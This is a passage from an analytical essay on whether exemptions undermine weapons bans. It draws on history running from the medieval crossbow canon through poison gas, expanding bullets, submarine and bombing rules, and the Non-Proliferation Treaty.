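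The ban eroded as its exemption widened, but the original exemption seems to have had little to do with it. The lawyers based their argument on the theory of just war, which went back to Saint Augustine, not on the permission to shoot at infidels, and they could have made the same argument about a canon that protected everybody. The timing also suggests that they were following existing practice. The dated works in Marek's account run from the 1220s to the 1290s, while Scharre and Lamberth say the crossbow was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

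The crossbow's usefulness and the Church's weakness therefore each explain the ban's failure at least as well as the exemption does. The same council forbade priests to marry, without exemption, and Jensen puts breaches of its various rules in the tens of thousands at least. Yet he warns against concluding that such rules did nothing, comparing them to speed limits, which few drivers obey but which still slow traffic. There might have been even more shooting without the canon, but nobody counted Europe's crossbows before and after the ban, so it is impossible to tell.

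### Guns for the rich and guns for the state

A ban that exempts some owners can give way when the weapon is urgently needed. In 1523, according to Scharre and Lamberth, Henry VIII of England forbade anyone with an income below 100 pounds a year to own a gun, which exempted the upper class. In 1543, when England went to war with France, he authorized guns for any male aged 16 or older.

The change came with a war, when the king needed men who could shoot, as one would expect if usefulness was the cause. None of the mechanisms that critics of exemptions describe is needed to explain it. Rich gun owners had no obvious reason to want their tenants armed, and the king did not have to cite their privilege as a precedent. The change may not have lasted, since a proclamation of 1546, after the peace with France, seems to have withdrawn the general permission. If so, Henry suspended his ban for a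 war, and it did not erode in the sense used here.

Japan restricted guns in the same period and kept the restriction for 250 years. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603 after a long civil war, made all gunsmiths move to one city and required government approval for every gun order. It approved almost no orders except its own. In 1609 it put the gunsmiths on a salary whether they made guns or not, which removed their reason to look for other customers. In the 1600s and 1700s the government was buying a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, gunsmiths made at most 15,000 small guns in a century, enough for 3 percent of the country's half a million samurai.

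Japan's government was in effect the only exempt user, and neither leakage nor lobbying undid the arrangement. Japan had weak neighbors, no serious internal threat apart from one brief rebellion in 1637, and a warrior class attached to its swords, whereas England had the French across the Channel. Japan's restriction ended after American warships arrived in 1853 and the Americans found coastal cannons more than 200 years old. Both governments exempted a favored group, so the exemption cannot explain why England's restriction gave way after twenty years while Japan's lasted for centuries.

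These few cases can disprove the claim that exemptions always ruin a ban, but they cannot show how often exemptions do so, because spectacular failures like the crossbow ban are the best remembered. Written rules are also a poor guide to conduct. Torkel Brekke, who studies the ethics of war in Asian civilizations, told Scharre and Lamberth that he finds it "very hard to say something sensible" about whether people followed them. He thinks that where a text states a clear norm, people were probably arguing over the practice. There is better evidence for modern treaties, because diplomats kept minutes of what governments asked for and why.

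### Expanding bullets

States have had more success with bans on types of bullet, though the early ones applied only between the parties. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets against each other for the rest of their war. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams, but only in wars among the states that accepted it. Scharre and Lamberth find that armies have followed its intent but not its exact terms. Armies use small exploding rounds against equipment, but have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person.

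The Hague Declaration of 1899 followed the same pattern. Its parties agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body." The promise applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined either side, a limit the conference also put in its declaration on gas. The bullets in question were British, made at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta after officers on India's northwest frontier complained that the army's new small-caliber rifle did not stop a charging man.

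Sir John Ardagh, a British general, defended expanding bullets in committee. He said a European soldier with a small bullet wound would leave the fight, while a "savage" would keep advancing and cut off your head. A Russian delegate answered that both were men who deserved the same treatment. He added that troops in a colony might suddenly have to fight a European army, so they would need two kinds of cartridge.

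The declaration already allowed what Ardagh wanted, since the peoples Britain was fighting on its colonial frontiers were not parties to it. Britain and the United States still voted against it, so the exemption did not at first bring in Britain, the state that had pressed hardest for one. Britain joined in 1907, but the United States never did.

Over the following century the exemption for outsiders disappeared. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the ban binds every state in every armed conflict, whoever the enemy is. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made using expanding bullets a war crime in wars between states. A 2010 amendment extended this to civil wars for states that accept it.

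Among the early cases, the end of the exemption for using expanding bullets against colonial enemies is the clearest counterexample to the claim that exemptions only grow. Moral argument played a part, since the Russian delegate's objection of 1899 became the accepted view. But armies also gave up little by renouncing these bullets. Around 1907 they were changing to light, pointed, very fast bullets, which often tumble when they hit and cause severe wounds without expanding, and keeping a separate stock of the older kind for colonial wars would have been a nuisance. If expanding bullets had remained the only way to stop a charge, the exemption might well have survived.

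The declaration against expanding bullets dealt only with war, so it never covered police forces. Many of them use expanding bullets today, including New York's, which adopted them in the late 1990s. These bullets are more likely to stay in the body of the person they hit, and so less likely to strike a bystander. The spread of police use is not erosion, because the ban was not meant to prevent it.

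Police use has, however, given a precedent to one government that wants the military ban read narrowly. The United States Department of Defense argues in its *Law of War Manual* (2015) that the law of war does not forbid expanding bullets as such. One of its reasons is that police forces use them widely, which it takes as a sign that states do not consider them inherently inhumane. But the United States had rejected the declaration in 1899, long before police use became common, so police use probably did not cause its position. American soldiers mostly carried ordinary jacketed bullets in the meantime, as the declaration would have required.

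## Poison gas and the exemptions for colonial wars, retaliation and policing

The 1899 conference that restricted expanding bullets also restricted poison gas, at a time when no army had a gas weapon ready. Diplomats have since replaced that short promise with a treaty that 193 states have joined. Every version of the ban left some people unprotected or allowed gas for some purpose, and most of these exemptions are old enough that their outcomes are known.

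### Shells and cylinders

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It did not cover gas released in other ways, or shells that also served another purpose. Like the declaration on bullets, it applied only to wars between parties.

Germany exploited the declaration's wording, which banned only projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 German gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held shrapnel as well as an irritant powder. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders, which were not projectiles, and let the wind carry it over the French lines. German officials also argued that France had started gas warfare, because French soldiers had brought tear gas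 to the front. Britain released chlorine in September, and by 1916 both sides were firing shells made to spread poison gas, which the declaration plainly forbade.

The gap in the declaration gave Germany a legal argument, but it probably did not cause the attack. The regulations on land warfare from the same conference forbade all poison and poisoned weapons, without mentioning projectiles. They bound the same armies and did not prevent the attack. The generals wanted a way through the trenches, and they would have wanted one just as much if the declaration had covered cylinders.

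### A promise among members

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess poison gas but left the victors free to do all three. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, follows the negotiations that turned this one-sided ban into a general one. In 1920, military officers advising the League of Nations at first preferred to exempt the use of gas against combatants, holding that such use was no crueler than that of some other weapons. Their president then conceded that nobody could confine gas to a defined area, so it would harm civilians too.

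The officers' idea came back at the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, where a subcommittee thought the only practicable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled the subcommittee and proposed banning all gas in war, the simple rule that Schelling later used as his example. The conference adopted the American proposal, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine rules and refused to ratify it.

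In Geneva in 1925, the United States tried again with a ban on exporting gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave the producers with gas and everyone else with none. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on trade would do little without a ban on use, since it would give producers a disproportionate advantage. The delegates dropped the export ban and wrote a separate protocol against use, which any state could join. Resentment of what was in effect an exemption for gas-producing countries thus led to a more general rule, which is consistent with Volokh's account of equality slopes.

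The Geneva Protocol still bound its members only "as between themselves." Zanders explains that this left them free to use gas against states that had not joined, colonies, which did not count as sovereign states, and insurgents. A member attacked with gas by another member could also respond with gas, and all members could keep making and storing it.

Many governments wrote two of these exemptions into their reservations. According to a list of parties printed with the *Geneva Protocol* (1925), France, Britain and the Soviet Union declared that the Protocol would bind them only toward other parties, and would stop binding them toward any enemy that broke it. The United States did not join until 1975, and reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from a nonprofit that works on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, concludes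 that the reservations and the contractual wording made the Protocol a no-first-use agreement.

### Gas against people who could not retaliate

Spain dropped mustard gas on rebels in northern Morocco in the 1920s. The Geneva Protocol would not have protected them even if it had already been in force, because they were insurgents in a colonial territory.

Italy's war in Ethiopia was different because both countries were parties to the Protocol. Italy had ratified it in 1928 without a reservation, and the printed list dates Ethiopia's accession to 18 September 1935, about two weeks before the Italian invasion. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, describes Ethiopian soldiers with traditional weapons, especially spears, facing an army that began the war with 300 aircraft. From December the Italians dropped mustard gas in bombs and sprayed it from the air.

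Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured Italian airman in late December 1935. But Mussolini had already authorized gas on 27 October, in a telegram to General Rodolfo Graziani, as a last resort to overcome resistance. Italy had breached the ban, and its defense stretched the retaliation exemption, which allowed gas only against an enemy that had itself used gas or germs.

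Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was exempt from any duty under it toward China, which had joined in 1929. Japanese troops used tear gas in China from 1937, then vomiting agents, and mustard gas from 1939. Despite the exemption, they had orders to mix the gas with smoke and leave no traces. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate in full measure. Japan hardly used gas against American forces.

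Gas did not spread from these wars to the war between strong powers in Europe, as it should have if exemptions set precedents. Italy fought Britain from 1940 without it, and the other armies there held back too. Attackers gassed both Ethiopia, which had a treaty right to protection, and China, which did not. Both victims lacked the means to retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

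On that view, the exemption for retaliation helped the ban, at least between states with gas of their own, because a government that promised never to retaliate with gas would have given up its best means of preventing an attack. Although the United States was not a party to the Geneva Protocol in 1943, Roosevelt promised that it would use such weapons only if its enemies used them first, roughly the same condition as in the reservations.

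### Closing the exemptions for targets and retaliation

A state that wants to be able to retaliate with gas has to keep stocks of it, and the United States and Russia eventually declared nearly 70,000 tonnes between them. The right to retaliate also gave states an excuse for using gas. Iraq had joined the Protocol in 1931 with both of the usual reservations, and it attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents from 1983. When Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz admitted this in 1988, he said that Iran had done it first, though United Nations investigators had repeatedly confirmed use by Iraq and had no comparable proof against Iran. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of Iraq's own citizens. The Protocol did not protect them because it was a promise between states.

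The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ended both exemptions. Each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Zanders explains that every state makes this commitment separately, so a breach by one does not release the others, and that it applies whether the victim is a party, a rebel or a citizen. According to a factsheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross, parties also may not develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons or prepare to use them. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

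The United States had been one of the main defenders of the right to retaliate with gas, and had wanted to keep a small stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. President George H. W. Bush gave up both positions in May 1991. American forces had just beaten Iraq without using gas, and they had many other ways to punish a gas attack. As with expanding bullets, the exemption ended once a main defender had little use for it.

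The Convention has no exemptions for targets, but it did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, has since found that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians.

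### The exemption for policing

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so chlorine is lawful for treating water but not in a bomb. National laws copy the Convention's list of permitted purposes. The version in Kiribati's act, published in the PacLII database of Pacific island law, has four: peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, and "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes." The law enforcement exemption is Article II(9)(d) of the Convention. Article I(5) forbids the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare."

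These two clauses settled an old dispute. In 1965 journalists reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that police forces around the world used the same gases. The early uses did resemble policing, but American troops were soon using CS, the most common modern tear gas, to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, often into gunfire or bombs. By the end of the decade they had used thousands of tons.

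Vietnam is good evidence for the precedent effect, and so is Britain's change of position on tear gas. In 1930 the British government stated that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas. In August 1969 police in Northern Ireland used CS on rioters, and in February 1970 the government announced that CS fell outside the Protocol because it was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930. After holding the broader reading of the ban for forty years, the government changed it within months of needing the gas at home. Keeping that reading would have made it awkward to explain to citizens why police were using a substance considered too cruel for war.

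Most governments resisted the narrower reading. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents in war. President Gerald Ford then narrowed American practice in Executive Order 11850, two days before the United States joined the Protocol in April 1975. The order renounced the first use of riot control agents in war except in "defensive military modes to save lives." Its examples were

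- controlling rioting prisoners of war,
- situations in which the enemy uses civilians to screen an attack,
- rescuing downed aircrews and escaping prisoners in remote areas,
- protecting convoys behind the front from rioters and terrorists.

The order permits use only for narrow purposes and with the president's advance approval each time. American forces have not returned to anything like their practice in Vietnam. The Senate made keeping the order a condition of its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Other governments think some of the order's examples, particularly the one about screened attacks, are hard to reconcile with Article I(5) of the convention.

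The law enforcement exemption widened again on 26 October 2002, when Russian security forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation of a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages. It knocked out both militants and hostages, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas and the poor medical care that followed. Four days later the health minister said that the substance was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Few governments objected, although the substance was not a riot control agent like tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure. Article II(9)(d) permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which implies that law enforcement covers more than riots and perhaps more than riot control agents.

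The parties to the Convention took 19 years to reject that reading. In December 2021, after a campaign led by Australia, Switzerland and the United States, they decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia against. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, so a government that voted no can still dispute whether the decision binds it.

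### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine first accused Russia of using chemical weapons in September 2022. Its army now keeps a count of attacks, most of them with grenades that hold CS or CN, an older tear gas. Euromaidan Press' *Nearly 12,000 Russian chemical attacks documented since 2022, Ukraine says* reports 6,540 incidents in 2025, with a peak of 894 in April, compared with fewer than 5,500 in the previous three years combined. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* to the OPCW puts the total above 12,500 by March 2026. In November the Ukrainian government put it at about 14,000, and Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) adds that 3,000 of those cases required medical attention.

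Ukraine benefits from a high count, and nobody has independently checked most of these incidents. If the totals are comparable, reported incidents fell from about 545 a month in 2025 to perhaps 190 a month between March and November 2026. That could reflect fewer attacks, slower reporting or a November total that leaves out the most recent months.

The OPCW has checked five incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region over three missions. The first mission covered an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, where soldiers heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. The man who went to look left the trench with streaming eyes (OPCW, 2024). Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. The second mission received four grenades from three incidents in October 2024, and all of them contained CS or related compounds (OPCW, 2025). The third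 mission concerned a drone that a Ukrainian guard had shot at. Both grenades found with the drone contained CS, and a wipe from its frame showed traces (OPCW, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit*, 2025).

Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the inspectors relied on witnesses, documents and video time stamps to confirm where the samples came from. They noted what they could not confirm, such as the date of one soldier's photograph. They did not name the user in any of the three reports. *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei 2025) quotes the inspectorate's explanation that its task was only to establish whether the grenades had been found along the front, not "where the grenades came from."

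Russia denies the accusations and says Ukraine uses chemicals itself. In early 2025 its delegation alleged discrepancies in the second report and questioned the handling of the samples. Yet the University of Navarra's *The Use of Riot Control Agents* (2026) reports that a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed in May 2023 to have dropped gas grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that Russian use had become "standardized and commonplace."

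On 17 November 2026, Ukraine sent the parties to the Convention a report on the September 2024 incident, the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. It relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade dropping on Ukrainian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the post a fabrication. On 25 November, officials of 34 countries and the European Union demanded an immediate end to the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. They also asked for the OPCW's help in identifying the perpetrators, according to *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026).

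Fading protest is a sign of erosion. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW (2025) counted 59 states behind a joint statement in 2024, while a later statement had 34. The drop may mean little, though, because the later statement came from heads of national non-proliferation departments and the two texts asked for different things.

### Cause or means

The policing exemption made these attacks easier. Russia may legally manufacture CS, train people to handle it and store as much as it likes. The Navarra article notes that a party must declare which riot control chemicals it holds, but not how much, who holds them or how it would deliver them. An inspector in Russia could report a single sarin shell as a breach, but not a warehouse full of CS grenades. The OPCW's missions to Ukraine have found tear gas and no nerve agents, as one would expect if an exemption steers an army toward the substances it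 can keep openly.

It is harder to show that the exemption caused Russia to want gas. The Convention has been in force since 1997, but the attacks became common only after 2022. Ukraine's delegation says that they were not widespread at first, and that Russia gradually increased them when it did not succeed quickly. A new grenade, the RG-Vo, reached Russian forces at the end of 2023. By then soldiers were fighting from dugouts, and tear gas forces people out into the open, as the Americans used it to do in Vietnam. The growth in attacks followed a military need, as the selection effect would predict.

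Nearly every party to the Convention also lets its police use tear gas. Few of them are known to have used it in battle since 1997, and none on this scale, so the exemption alone cannot explain Russia's alleged use. The United States said in 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that police may not use on rioters. If that is right, Russia was willing to use gas that the exemption does not cover.

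Abolishing the exemption would probably have made the attacks smaller and easier to prove. Russia would have had to build secret factories for the grenades or improvise with industrial chemicals, as Syria did with chlorine. But governments would have been very unlikely to sign a convention that banned their own riot police from using gas, and without the Convention the large stockpiles of nerve agents might still exist.

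### The taboo

The political scientist Richard Price has the best-known explanation of why gas became taboo. He sees this as partly an accident. The 1899 declaration condemned gas shells before soldiers could get used to them, and in the 1920s the American chemical industry exaggerated the horrors of gas to win money for its programs, which made the public hate gas more. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, an American history program, he adds that governments that used gas would not admit it, which strengthened the idea that using it was aberrant. By the end of the century, the tentative prohibition had become firm.

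Price also stresses that the taboo developed as a rule among countries that called themselves civilized. The Protocol appeals to "the general opinion of the civilized world," and its drafters saw colonial subjects as outside that world. The target exemption therefore helped give the norm its prestige, which survived when later generations dropped the exemption. This account fits the closing of the exemption in 1993 better than a theory that any exemption undermines a ban.

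Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain why states held back from using chemical and nuclear weapons. The gas attacks in Ethiopia and China count against their argument, because the attackers did not fear retaliation and did not hold back. Japan's concealment of its gas use is better evidence for their view. Its army had no treaty duty and did not fear a Chinese reply, so it had no reason to hide its gas unless it expected condemnation.

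After sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. Syria's later chlorine attacks suggest that this was too hopeful about how governments would behave. Denial shows that a government expects an admission to harm it, but the government can keep doing what it denies for years.

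Russia has acknowledged using gas for policing but denied using it in war. After the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, its health minister identified the gas within days, because the government thought the policing exemption gave it a right to use it. In Ukraine, its diplomats have denied using tear gas instead of arguing, as Rusk did in 1965, that it is as harmless in a trench as in a street. Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention seems to have ruled out that argument, but it has not stopped the grenades. The ban has therefore eroded in practice in Ukraine, though the taboo on admitting a breach has held.

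## Arms treaties compared, with and without exemptions

Gas is only one weapon, and two world wars shaped its history, so scholars have compared it with bombers, submarines, mines and nuclear bombs to find out why some limits on weapons last. They agree that useful weapons are hard to ban, but disagree on whether exemptions help or hurt a ban.

### Two lists of what makes a ban work

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and identifies six traits that affect whether states accept limits on them. States resist limits on weapons that are effective, that armies have already deployed widely, that upset the existing military order, or that cause wounds field hospitals know how to treat. They are more willing to limit weapons that have become notorious with the public. Novelty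 can make limits easier or harder to agree on, since governments agreed early on rules for gas but not for nuclear bombs.

All six traits describe the weapon, not the wording of the ban. If Watts is right, what a weapon can do matters more than whether the ban has an exemption. Watts also explains why partial bans might fail more often even if exemptions did no harm. Governments have been slow to give up widely deployed weapons but have sometimes accepted limits on their use. Incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers reach soldiers in bunkers better than almost anything else, so a 1980 protocol restricts their use only near civilians. Partial rules therefore tend to cover the weapons that armies most want to keep.

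Crootof (2015), a law professor, asked whether states could ban autonomous weapons and listed eight traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Four are traits of the weapon itself, which may cause needless suffering, strike indiscriminately, be not very effective, or have a substitute. The other four are an earlier rule limiting the weapon, a public campaign against it, commitment from the states that make and use it, and a clear and narrow prohibition.

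Crootof thinks exemptions can help a ban by keeping it narrow. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers still allows armies to dazzle people temporarily, and to blind them by accident while aiming a laser at equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work on germs for protective and peaceful purposes. But the 1907 declaration against bombing from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature," which may have discouraged states from joining. Crootof also sees a drawback to exemptions. Exempting defensive autonomous weapons would bring more states into a ban, but it would also let armies keep investing in the technology that campaigners want to stop.

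### Bombing and submarines

Scharre and Lamberth come closer to the opposite view. They find that complete bans on weapons such as gas, exploding bullets, blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines have mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and not others failed in wartime. Their main evidence is the wartime use of bombers and submarines.

The Hague rules of 1907 forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, which left defended ones open to attack. When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended.

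Germany and Britain were more careful with each other, since each could retaliate. Hitler forbade air attacks on the British navy unless the British attacked first, and Britain bombed German ships but held back from targets on land. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, a figure that Allied newspapers inflated to 30,000. Britain then began to attack oil and rail targets inside Germany, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the surrounding cities. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler promised to eradicate British cities.

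According to Scharre and Lamberth, each government believed it was answering the other, and neither decided that it would gain by ending restraint. The exemption for military targets made this mistake easy, because a bomb on a city could be an accident, a near miss at a factory, or the start of a campaign of terror. A gas attack would have been much harder to misread. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots, but they had to trust thousands of airmen to find the right target in the dark.

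The submarine rules failed for a different reason. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships, supposedly for defense only, and told their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. After periods of restraint, it dropped all limits in January 1917.

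Treaties of 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules on submarine warfare. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but he began to relax the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The submarine rule failed mainly because submarines could not follow it and survive. Scharre and Lamberth instead blame the lack of a line as clear as "no gas." A rule that let submarines attack only warships would also have exempted some targets, but crews could have obeyed it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked, but other governments refused one when Russia proposed it in 1899 and again when Britain did at the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922. So in practice the choice was between a partial rule and no rule.

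They name two groups of exceptions to their finding. Parties to the treaties on mines and cluster munitions promise never to use these weapons "under any circumstances," but the definitions leave out some similar weapons. Australia, for instance, made sure the definition of a cluster munition excluded one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank charges. The other group is the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had complicated rules and often lasted. These treaties needed agreement from only two parties, and they limited what each side built in peacetime rather than what its soldiers did in battle.

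In both groups, exemptions seem to do less harm when officials can apply them before the fighting starts. An engineer can check a shell against a definition at a desk, while a bomber crew has to judge under fire whether a target is exempt. Definitions can still leave gaps. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers only those "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) traces long disputes over other burning munitions to that phrase. White phosphorus, which armies use mainly to make smoke, falls outside the definition, and Israel used it in populated parts of Gaza in 2008 and 2009.

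### Counting the cases

Scharre and Lamberth's summary table lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, with a short verdict on each. They do not total the verdicts. The count below does, but it leaves out four rows, which cover three ancient rules whose success is unknown and the proposed submarine bans, which never took effect. Of the other 40, the table describes 29 as bans or norms against a weapon and 11 as limits or regulations. A rule counts as having held if Scharre and Lamberth judge it successful on the whole, and as not having held if they call it failed, short-lived, collapsed or only partly successful.

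| How the rows are sorted | Complete bans that held | Partial bans that held |
|---|---|---|
| By the table's own labels | 24 of 29 (83%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| After moving three failed bans that had gaps | 24 of 26 (92%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| After also moving eight lasting bans that had exemptions | 16 of 18 (89%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| After also dropping four caps on numbers | 16 of 18 (89%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

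As the table labels them, complete bans do far better than partial ones. The table counts the crossbow canon, the 1899 declaration on gas shells and the 1907 rule on undefended towns as complete bans, though each left some targets or methods unrestricted. All three failed, so moving them to the partial group widens the gap.

Eight bans that lasted had exemptions too. Japan's gun restrictions exempted the government, the Geneva Protocol had reservations allowing retaliation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons allow protective research, and the chemical one allows police to use tear gas. The bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions have exemptions in their definitions or detailed provisions. Reclassifying these eight as partial bans raises the success rate of partial bans from 14 to 45 percent. Four other agreements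 counted as partial bans, such as the naval limits between the world wars, capped numbers and exempted nobody. Without them, half of the partial bans held.

This count excludes clauses that limited a treaty to wars between its members, because older treaties on the conduct of war commonly had one. Counting those clauses as exemptions would move several more successes, including the ban on expanding bullets, into the partial group.

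Complete bans still held much more often than partial ones, but the 16 that held include bans on weapons in Antarctica, on the moon and on the seabed, on saw-backed bayonets, and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Few generals wanted any of these, whereas the partial bans include the rules on bombing, submarines, mines, gas and nuclear weapons. This pattern is consistent with the selection effect. Complete bans on weapons that armies badly wanted could settle whether completeness or low demand explains the difference, but the table has almost none.

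The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles had no exemptions, and it lasted about three decades. It still came under strain because China, which was not a party, remained free to build such missiles. Russia complained about this from 2007, and American strategists had the same worry. Russia then broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

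Leaving out proposals that never took effect also makes complete bans look more successful than they are. Governments rejected a proposed ban on submarines, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them completely.

### The five exempt nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the best-known user exemption in arms control. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. In return, the treaty gives all members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

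When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. Scharre and Lamberth report that the treaty gets credit for rolling back or containing nuclear programs in several countries, including Libya and South Africa. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

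Crootof points out that the treaty's record can also be read less favorably, because only five of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to it. The number of nuclear-armed states could also have stayed low for reasons other than the exemption, since bombs are hard to build and many countries that could build them rely on American protection. But if exempting the strongest states tended to ruin a ban, this treaty should have failed early.

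The Baruch Plan, an earlier proposal, failed partly because it exempted only one of two rivals. The United States offered it in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international body, but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes an argument that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The treaty's exemption covered both superpowers, which gave them a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

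The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons have only partly kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and China is building more.

Exemptions around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also widened. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes and to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In September 2008, at American urging, the group waived this condition for India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the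 civilian ones to inspection, and continue its pause in testing. India thus received much of what the treaty offers states for giving up nuclear weapons, although it had refused to join.

Pakistan asked for the same waiver and did not get it. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them. The waiver gave Pakistan an argument for its own exemption, but the group has not granted a second waiver, and no member has left the treaty because of the first.

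The other widening concerns submarines. Under the standard inspection agreement, a member without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as powering a submarine. No country had used this exemption when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 that Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium and will receive its fuel in sealed reactors.

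In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea asked President Trump for help obtaining fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, and in November the United States announced its approval for South Korea to build them. The order of events fits the precedent effect, but South Korea had started a secret project to build such submarines in 2003, long before the Australian deal, and it had a new reason to want them because North Korea was building one. The deal probably did more to make American approval possible than to make South Korea want the submarines. They will not carry nuclear weapons, so they do not breach the treaty, but a country with its own supply of naval fuel would be closer to a bomb.

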